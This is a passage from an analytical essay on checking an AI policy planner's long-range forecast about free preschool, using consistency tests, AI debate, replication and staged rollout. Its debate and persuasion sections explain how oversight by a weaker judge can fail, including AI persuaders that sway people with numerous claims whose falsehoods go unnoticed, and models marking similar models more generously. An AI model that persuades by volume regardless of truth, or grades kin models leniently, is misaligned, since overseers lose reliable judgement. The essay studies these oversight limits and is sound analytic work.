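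where *a* is P(A), *b* is P(B given A) and *c* is P(A and B). The planner's three answers give a V of about 0.024. Paleka and colleagues count anything from 0.01 upwards as a violation, which is roughly the score for giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these checks for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. Its first test showed that even Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, can contradict itself. Rotating or mirroring a position in ways that make no difference to the game usually left the program's evaluation about the same, but in rare cases changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

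Researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast events as late as 2050 and scored its inconsistencies on a scale from 0 to 1. Its answers broke the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1, by more than 0.2 in 11% of cases. They broke a rule about conditional probabilities by that much in 59%. Telling the model to consider the opposite question before answering cut large negation errors to 3%, but large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question became more common, from 12.5% to 17%.

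Paleka and colleagues then tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They ran eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten consistency rules and compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. A correlation near 1 in the table means that the forecasters with the most violations were also the least accurate.

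| Measure compared with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the multiplication rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of the negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Violations of all ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency still predicted accuracy slightly better than the exam did, although there were few forecasters. The choice of rule also matters a great deal, since negation errors did not predict accuracy at all on the news questions. Officials testing the planner should favour questions like the three about wages and repayment.

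To count consistency in the planner's favour on preschool, the cabinet would have to assume that this relationship also holds over 26 years. Paleka and colleagues began work on longer horizons by writing 900 questions, as of October 2024, about events up to 2028. One asks whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. They built 3,000 checks from these questions, and GPT-4o failed 66% of those on the multiplication rule and 49% of those on negation. Once the questions resolve, researchers could test whether consistency predicted accuracy over three or four years, but they would need forecasts from many models, and the paper reports results for only one.

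Newer models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on shares and calculated the profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against each model's answers. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the results in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

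Irrelevant details, such as a note from the user saying that their phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one query removed nearly all the contradictions. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models highly consistent on related outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. Officials should therefore ask their questions in separate sessions to find contradictions, and together to get usable numbers.

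Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years away. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons, about four times the next-day figure. It didn't grow between two years and ten, which is mildly encouraging for a long-horizon planner. The long-range questions had more complicated wording, so the distance in time may not explain the difference from the next-day figure.

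### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar distinguish coherence from accuracy with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, which breaks no rule of probability. A planner could pass a coherence test just as easily by calculating all its probabilities from one simulation. If the simulation has the wrong wage curve, every answer will be wrong but consistent with the others.

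Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts by replacing conflicting answers with the nearest consistent ones. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably more accurate. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced its violations of four rules but increased its violations of the negation rule by 46%.

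Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why mechanically correcting a contradiction can introduce an error. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. Changing both numbers to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the correction replaces a correct first estimate with a wrong one.

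Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before reconciling them. The model reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to under 3%. A language model without this training removed every violation but worsened the original forecasts' Brier score by 4%.

A contradiction therefore proves that the planner is wrong somewhere, but passing the test shows only that its answers could all be true together. Good forecasters also contradict themselves, so a contradiction alone is not a reason to dismiss the planner. Before the correction, the sum of GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. A contradiction matters if it could change the decision. If the cabinet would open the preschools at a 45% chance of success but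 not at 30%, it needs to find out which of the planner's three answers is wrong before it votes.

The rules also assume that a forecast doesn't affect its own outcome. Fluri and colleagues point out that when a prediction is performative, meaning it does affect the outcome, more than one forecast may be able to come true. The planner could therefore give two different answers without either being a mistake.

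### Debate before a judge

Consistency checks can't find a false premise that fits everything else the planner says, but an opponent might. In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person who may know less than either decides who won. For a policy recommendation, it could work like this:

1. The planner states its recommendation and the claims that support it.
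2. A critic, which may be a rival model or another copy of the planner, picks the claim it considers weakest and explains what is wrong with it.
3. The planner defends that claim with more specific claims or evidence.
4. The critic attacks one part of the defence, and the two continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge decides that point, and the result counts for or against the whole recommendation.

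In the preschool case, the critic could start from the planner's own figures. If preschool raises the share of pupils who finish school by 3 percentage points, and finishing raises pay by 10%, average pay rises by only 0.3%. With average pay of $50,000 and a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gains about $45 a year per child, whereas the planner's simulation assumed $1,000.

The planner might reply that its figures for schooling and pay are minimums, and that most of the gain comes from other effects, such as higher pay for children who would have finished school anyway or lower spending on prisons. The critic would then ask for evidence of those gains, which aren't among the seven links. The judge needs only to multiply the planner's figures to see that the recommendation rests mainly on claims the planner hasn't listed.

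Debate relies on the assumption that a flaw is easier to point out than to hide. This is plausible when the argument leads to a sum or document the judge can check. It is less plausible when the planner has made many estimates slightly too optimistic, because the critic can't show that any one of them is clearly wrong. A critic built on the same model may share the planner's blind spots. It can also attack only the written argument, which may not reflect how the planner reached its recommendation.

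The assumption is weakest for link 6. The critic can claim that employers will stop paying extra for schooling, the planner can deny it, and both can cite past expansions of schooling. Further argument won't produce a fact about the 2050s that the judge can look up.

The value of surviving a debate depends on how often critics succeed. Suppose half of all such recommendations have a fatal flaw. A good critic convinces the judge of a real flaw 80% of the time, and defeats a sound recommendation 10% of the time with a false objection. The share of surviving recommendations that are still flawed is

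(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

If the critic exposes only 30% of real flaws, the share is 44%, so surviving the debate has told the cabinet almost nothing.

To measure these rates, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Most debate experiments therefore use such questions, for example about a text that only the debaters can read, and test whether a weaker judge answers more of them correctly after hearing both sides. Applying such a result to preschool assumes that critics expose a bad wage forecast as reliably as a misreading of a text. But a judge can settle a dispute over a text by reading the disputed passage, and there is no such passage to check for link 6.

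### What it means when the judge is convinced

A judge may also be persuaded by a wrong argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint first released in June 2026, reports experiments on how persuasive AI systems have become. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. These experiments and a final one on charitable giving covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

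The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 6 points more than the debaters. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was 4 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In the charity experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

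The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the systems made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved.

Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's feeling that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

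A judge's verdict is evidence for a recommendation only if sound arguments convince judges more often than unsound ones. If the planner convinces a judge 60% of the time when it is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong, a favorable verdict multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.09. A more persuasive planner could raise both percentages without making the verdict stronger evidence.

In the experiments, though, each person heard from one persuader, and nobody argued the other side. An equally capable critic might have exposed the false claims, which is the main reason to hold a debate instead of having the planner present its case alone. The proposals had no agreed right answer, so the results show how far opinions moved but not whether they moved toward the truth. The participants were also taking an online survey, whereas a cabinet would have advisers and more time.

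The follow-up gives a reason to use that time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A cabinet that hears the planner's case in spring and votes in autumn may therefore be less swayed by the presentation than one that votes the same day.

Officials could also limit each side to a dozen claims and have staff check every one before the judge decides. Staff can check a dozen claims in a week, but not 37 during a 14-minute conversation. The limit alone, without the checks, would make the planner less persuasive but wouldn't make its true claims any more convincing than its false ones.

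## Independent replication and agreement between models

A cabinet that has heard the planner and its critics can also have someone else repeat the work. If ten planners from different companies all recommended free preschool, most ministers would find that more convincing than a single recommendation. How much weight the agreement deserves depends on whether the ten planners would have made different mistakes.

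### Rerunning, redoing and starting afresh

People use the word "replication" for three checks that reveal different errors.

| Check | In the preschool case | What it can reveal | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same analysis | Run the planner's simulation again | Slips in arithmetic, undocumented steps | Every doubtful assumption |
| Redo it with other methods | Estimate the value of schooling from the same records in other ways | A result that depends on one choice | Faults in the records |
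| Start afresh | Ask another team or model for advice without showing it the planner's answer | Mistakes peculiar to the first planner | Mistakes that both make |

Even rerunning a study's analysis requires good records. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to recover 72 results from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched every result except one, which appears to be a misprint. Without the code, Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1% of the results on average. The published study left out four choices about the sample, such as how to treat the value that marked missing incomes.

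A result can be reproduced and still depend on one debatable choice. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used AI agents to list defensible alternatives to the choices made in ten published studies, then ran 1,755 versions of the analyses. The agents had first reproduced the original results of all ten, but for two of the studies, no version gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. The ten were not a random sample, and AI agents decided which alternatives were defensible, so this doesn't show how fragile published research is in general. But the typical cost was only $56 per study, so a ministry could afford to check all the research behind links 3 to 5.

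A replication that starts from scratch tests the most, because a new team can choose different data and draw a different causal graph. Even so, a single replication may not be enough to reach a conclusion. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined methods that a project had used to judge replications of 274 effects in the social sciences and business. They found that, with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contained too little information for a definite conclusion.

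### The effective number of opinions

Suppose *n* planners each estimate how much preschool will raise pay. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two planners have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as precise:

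*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The same formula reduces the effective number of cases in a track record when the cases are related. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For ten planners whose errors correlate at 0.6, *m* is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. The table gives other examples.

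| Correlation of errors | 3 planners | 10 planners | 100 planners | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so consulting more planners soon stops helping unless their errors become less alike.

The formula describes the precision of an average, and a unanimous verdict can be worth even less. Suppose a planner says that wages will hold (link 6) 70% of the time when they will and 30% of the time when they won't. One yes multiplies the odds that wages will hold by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Ten independent yeses multiply them by about 4,800. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that all ten planners repeat one shared judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation is again 0.6, and ten yeses multiply the odds by

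(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 2.4

In this case the other nine planners add almost nothing to the first.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Developers often combine different language models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%.

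The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would match more often than if they chose at random. But some matches are hard to explain by tempting answers alone. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

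More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cabinet therefore shouldn't assume that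 better planners will make more independent mistakes.

Asking one planner to review another has a related weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after correction for accuracy.

Later studies let us estimate directly how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), single models rated the same items ten times. The study of cryptographic software had five models classify packages. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers what follows from short texts. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 on the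 measures least affected by extreme values. The figure in the table is calculated by applying the formula to that range.

| Opinions | Task | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ratings by one model | Rating the same items repeatedly | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| 5 models | Classifying software | 1.6 |
| 9 models from 7 developers | Judging what follows from a text | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 15 small models | Estimating quantities | 1.4 to 1.6 |
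| 10 people | Judging what follows from a text | 4.0 to 5.8 |

On one of Kohli's three datasets, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the models had made mistakes independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "mistakes" may be defensible readings. But on a separate task with definite answers, the nine models also provided only as much information as two independent ones. None of these tasks resembles a forecast for the 2050s, where the models' mistakes could be more or less correlated.

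### Many analysts with the same data

People can reach very different answers from the same evidence. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues recorded every choice they could identify in each team's work, but those choices left more than 95% of the variation in the results unexplained.

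In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose between measures of immigration and among six policy areas. Breznau and Rinke answer in their *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that they wanted to reproduce the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. For preschool, precise wording like that of the seven links should remove some of the disagreement. But a ministry that hires only one team won't know how much other teams' estimates would have differed.

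Human teams aren't fully independent either. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau in which researchers' earlier views on immigration were associated with their methods and conclusions. Researchers who work together may also share habits. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another study with many analysts, the only two who chose a particular statistical model worked at the same institute.

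Alizadeh and colleagues also had Claude Code and Codex each analyze the immigration question in 20 separate runs. The agents' methods varied at least as much as the human teams' methods, and their estimates were mostly similar to the teams'. However, the two agents' analyses resembled each other more than either resembled the human analyses. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, typical similarity was 0.55 between the agents, 0.45 between Codex and people, and 0.38 between Claude Code and people.

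Gao and Xiao had 150 agents running on two Claude models test six hypotheses about share trading. None of the agents used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, although the instructions may have steered the agents away from it. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures, while all the Opus agents used another. A hundred runs of one planning model may therefore show that model's habits instead of the range of reasonable methods.

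Contact between analysts can produce agreement without adding evidence. After Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five top-rated reports, estimates became much more alike within the measures the agents converged on, largely because they copied the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. In early trials without strict separation, agents had found and copied one another's files.

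A shared instruction can have the same effect. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses and varied the attitude the prompt gave the analyst. Depending on the dataset, the prompt most eager for confirmation raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with the most sceptical prompt. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that fitted the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates as a whole hardly changed. If an education ministry sends ten planners the same leading question, they may agree only because of how the question was worded.

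### Shared ancestry and the meaning of agreement

Climate scientists faced this problem before AI developers did. They have dozens of climate models, but research groups borrow code from one another and build new models from old ones. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman arranged models in a family tree by how similar their simulated climates were. Models with shared code tended to appear close together, and most models were strongly tied to their predecessors. Weighting every model equally therefore gives a large family more influence than a model built separately.

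Knowing which models share a developer would be less useful for choosing planners. In Kohli's main test, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a developer's models and 0.39 between developers, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Choosing the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the effective number of opinions from 2.2 to 1.9. Most of the correlation between language models' errors extends across developers, and overlapping training text is a plausible cause.

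The philosopher Wendy Parker examined what agreement can prove in *When Climate Models Agree*, published in 2011. She considered several arguments for trusting a prediction on which all the models agree:

- If at least one of the models is probably right about the matter, the prediction is probably true, because the right model is among those that agree. This requires evidence that the group probably includes a right one.
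- If the models would agree more often when the prediction is true than when it is false, agreement should raise confidence. A shared error can make them agree in both cases.
- If the models support the prediction in separate ways, it can survive the failure of one model's assumptions. That protection disappears when they all rely on the same assumption.

Parker concluded that nobody had shown that these conditions held for the climate models of the time and the long-term predictions of most interest, so the models' agreement alone did not make those predictions likely. Climate scientists also have well-tested physics and a record of past projections. Planners that agree about wages in the 2050s have no comparable support, so the cabinet would need some other reason to think at least one of them is right.

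### Scoring forecasters by agreement

Some researchers use agreement to score answers to questions that nobody can settle in time. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In a simple version, a forecaster who reports a probability *r* receives a penalty of

(*r* − *g*)²

where *g* is the middle forecast of a separate group working on the same question.

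Scoring forecasters on how closely their answers match one another's can reward honest effort. If they can't communicate, each needs to choose an answer the others are likely to choose. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because those questions had answers. Using the method for preschool policy assumes that people try just as hard to be accurate when no answer will arrive for decades.

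Agreement scores don't detect errors that all the forecasters share. Suppose the true chance that wages hold is 30%, but everyone has read the same textbook and says 80%. They all receive a perfect score. If one forecaster has better evidence and reports 30% instead, that forecaster receives a penalty of 0.25. If the outcome could be observed, the same forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.21, much better than the others' 0.46. The agreement score therefore penalizes the forecaster the cabinet most needs to hear. Two copies of the same planner would also predict each other almost perfectly, however wrong they were.

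Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen designed a related method, the *self-resolving prediction market*. Forecasters report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market may close at random after any report. Most forecasters are paid according to how close they came to the final forecast, while the last few receive a fixed sum. The final forecast stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most information. Under the designers' assumptions, forecasters do best by reporting honestly if they expect the others to do so. But later forecasters improve on earlier ones only if they bring new information, and ten planners trained on much the same text may bring very little.

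*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by the method's developers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes agreement as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scoring rather than a replacement for it. The paper acknowledges that the gains in information may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Making replication more independent

The easiest improvement is to keep the planners apart until each has submitted its answer. Officials can also have different people write the questions and require every planner to state in advance which result would count against preschool. Claude Code declared support in at least ten of the 12 runs in which it was told to find support and did not set a rule for its verdict.

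Using different theories may help more than using models from different companies. Some economists think schooling raises pay mainly by making workers more productive. Others think it mainly shows employers which applicants were already able, so the advantage shrinks when everyone has it. Officials could have one team forecast wages using the first theory and another team using the second. If both teams found that preschool repays its cost, the cabinet wouldn't need to know which theory is right, but if only one did, the cabinet would know that its decision depends on that question.

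Developers could train planners on different text, and a ministry could reward one team for finding errors in another's work. Adding people may also help, although Kohli's estimate for human panels treats annotators as interchangeable. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues, which included models built on an alternative network design called Mamba, suggests that switching designs may not make mistakes much more diverse.

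Officials can check whether such measures work by giving the planners questions with known answers, such as the results of unpublished trials, and measuring how strongly their errors correlate. Kohli calculates that cutting the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine models worth 3.5 independent opinions instead of 2.2. Independence isn't enough by itself, because a planner that answered at random would be independent of the others but useless.

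No arrangement of planners can remove errors that come from having only one recorded history, because all of them learn about preschool from the same few long-run studies and about wages from the same past labour markets. If the Boston lottery overstated the benefit by chance, every planner that relies on it will have the same error.

Suppose each planner's estimate of the pay gain contains a shared error, typically 3 percentage points, and a separate error, typically 4. One planner's total error is then typically √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Averaging ten planners' estimates reduces the typical error to √(3² + 4²/10), or about 3.3 points, but adding more planners can't bring it below 3. The spread of the estimates reflects only the separate errors, because the shared error moves every estimate by the same amount. Officials who used that spread to judge the average of ten would therefore put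 its typical error at about 1.3 points, less than half the true figure. The shared error shrinks only when someone adds new evidence to the record, for example by running another preschool lottery.

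## Acting in stages that can be reversed

A new preschool lottery would add evidence and could also be the first stage of the programme. If the cabinet opens preschools in a few districts and can close them again, it only has to believe that the first stage is unlikely to do much damage and that the results will show whether to continue. It can act on that without believing the planner's whole forecast.

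The belief about the results depends on extrapolation, which works only if any serious harm appears while the government can still withdraw, and appears in a small programme as well as in a national one.

### A staged preschool programme

Suppose the country has 400 districts. A staged version of the programme could have four steps:

1. Publish thresholds. Before any child enrols, the cabinet states which results would lead it to expand, wait or withdraw.
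2. Run a pilot. Forty districts open preschools and hold lotteries for the places, so that officials can compare winners with losers.
3. Stagger the rollout. If the pilot passes, the other districts open preschools over six years in an order drawn by lot. Districts still waiting for their turn serve as the comparison.
4. Expand or withdraw. On dates set in advance, officials apply the published thresholds.

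The thresholds have to allow for chance. Link 2 requires preschool to raise school-entry scores by 0.2 standard deviations. With 800 winners and 800 losers, chance typically shifts the measured difference by √(2/800), or 0.05, and by more if sharing a teacher makes classmates' scores more alike. A programme with a true effect of exactly 0.2 would therefore miss a 0.2 threshold half the time. The cabinet could expand at 0.2 or above, withdraw below 0.1 and extend the pilot in between. It would then wrongly withdraw from such a programme only about 2% of the time. If it set the thresholds after seeing the results, ministers could find a reason to call almost any number a success.

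A staggered rollout also creates a lasting comparison group. A child who turns four the year before the local preschool opens never gets a place, even after every district has one. In the 2050s, researchers could compare these children's adult earnings with those of people born in the same year in districts that opened earlier. The results would come too late for today's cabinet, but they would help a later government decide whether to keep the programme.

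### Signposts and triggers in the Rhine Delta

Water managers plan for even longer periods, and some of them have turned staging into a formal method. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out one version, in which planners first estimate how long each possible action will keep meeting their objective. An action's *sell-by date* is when they expect it to stop doing so, which depends on how the climate and the economy change. A *pathway* is a sequence of actions in which a new one takes over when the last one is no longer enough. Planners monitor *signposts*, such as sea level, and take a step chosen in advance when a signpost reaches a set value, called its *trigger*.

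Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for large parts of the Netherlands. One objective was to limit water shortages to about once in ten years over the next century. The table shows some of the actions they considered.

| Action | Enough until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Improve current management with flexible water levels | 2030 to 2040 | Little or none |
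| Raise the lake by 0.1 metres with existing structures | 2050 to 2060 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 metres | 2070 to 2090 | Low |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 metres | After 2100 | Moderate |

The resulting plan starts with flexible water levels and more efficient water use. It postpones the largest rise in the lake's water level because nobody expects to need it before 2080, but keeps it possible by limiting construction outside the dikes. The government's Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and water supply, included the case in its guide to adaptive planning and began developing its own pathways. Planners have also drawn up an adaptive plan for the Thames Estuary in England.

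Governments can evidently use the method, but this doesn't show that it leads to better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that a planning method can't be proved to work by a short-term result, or by watching one plan over time without a rival plan for comparison. So, like the planner, the method can't be validated by a track record. Its dates are also rough, because they came from expert judgement and earlier studies. Newer model runs moved the sell-by date of the current water plan from about 30 years away to about 50. A government that had fixed the date for its next step in advance would have acted about 20 years early, while one that waited for a trigger based on measured water use could have adjusted.

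A trigger also has to leave time to act. If training a preschool teacher takes four years, a trigger set off only when classes have no teacher comes four years too late. Some changes are also hard to notice. Sea level rises gradually, but peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a lasting change in them could go undetected for a long time. In preschool, officials would see unfilled teaching posts within a term, but booms and recessions could hide a shrinking pay advantage for years.

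RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) proposes that AI systems monitor policies and suggest corrections when the measurements deviate from what was expected, with people making the final decisions. It reports no results. The cabinet should have someone other than the planner choose the signposts, because a planner that overlooked an effect in its forecast may also fail to monitor it.

### What a pilot is worth

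A government should sometimes postpone a policy even when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. Economists trace this idea to two 1974 works, one by Claude Henry and the other *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Arrow and Fisher. *Quasi-option value* is the value of what a decision-maker can learn by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, it arises when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. It can arise even if the decision-maker doesn't dislike risk.

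Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −120, and that nobody can undo it. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

The government could instead run a pilot that costs 5. The delay shrinks all the effects by a tenth, to +90 and −108. If the pilot shows for certain whether the policy is good or bad, the government goes ahead only if it is good, and the pilot option is worth

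0.6 × 90 − 5 = 49

If the pilot shows nothing, the government faces the same gamble as before, only later:

0.9 × 12 − 5 = 5.8

The pilot can therefore quadruple the value of the government's choice or halve it, depending on what it shows. Most pilots are somewhere in between. Suppose a pilot gives the right answer with probability *q*, whether the policy is good or bad. If the government follows the answer, its choice is worth

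0.6 × 90*q* − 0.4 × 108(1 − *q*) − 5 = 97.2*q* − 48.2

| How often the pilot is right | Value of running it first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 (the government does best to ignore the result and act) |
| 60% | 10.1 |
| 70% | 19.8 |
| 80% | 29.6 |
| 100% | 49.0 |

Running the pilot is better than acting immediately, which is worth 12, if its result is correct more than about 62% of the time. A pilot therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile.

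Even so, a three-year pilot of an effect that takes twenty years may fall short of it, because the pilot can measure only early outcomes, which may predict late ones poorly. Preschool raised early scores in both Tennessee and Boston, but later results differed greatly between the two. If good and bad programmes both raise early scores, the results of a pilot that measures those scores will always support going ahead. In the example, the pilot would be right 60% of the time because 60% of such policies are good, but it would still be worth only 5.8 because it would never stop a bad one.

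### Harm that arrives after the last chance to withdraw

David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a related problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*, and it applies to policies too. Withdrawal prevents a harm only if

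time to detect the harm + time to withdraw < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose preschool enrols 400,000 four-year-olds a year and leaves them with less self-control, which lowers their pay at 30. By the time the first pay figures arrive, 26 year groups, or 10.4 million children, will have attended. Closing the preschools then would protect only the children who haven't started yet, because the others can't redo that year. Engineers can, by contrast, design a nuclear waste repository so that later generations can retrieve the waste.

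Haasnoot and colleagues summarise Collingridge's advice as keeping decisions correctable, monitoring their effects extensively and staying flexible. This helps when a harm shows early signs. If the damage to self-control showed up as bad behaviour at age seven, for example, a government measuring behaviour could stop the programme after a few year groups. But if nothing is visible for 25 years, the programme will pass every threshold in that time, and each pass may make the cabinet more confident while the harm grows.

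### A Kenyan programme that worked for a charity

Some effects never appear in a pilot because it is too small, however long officials wait. Kenya's experience with contract teachers is an example. These teachers work for a fixed term and earn less than civil servants, and their schools can in principle decline to renew their contracts if they perform badly. In a trial in western Kenya, a non-profit's contract-teacher programme raised their pupils' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations.

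The government announced a national version in 2009. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that ran alongside it from June 2010 to October 2011. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, another could hire one through the government on the same terms, and the third got no contract teacher.

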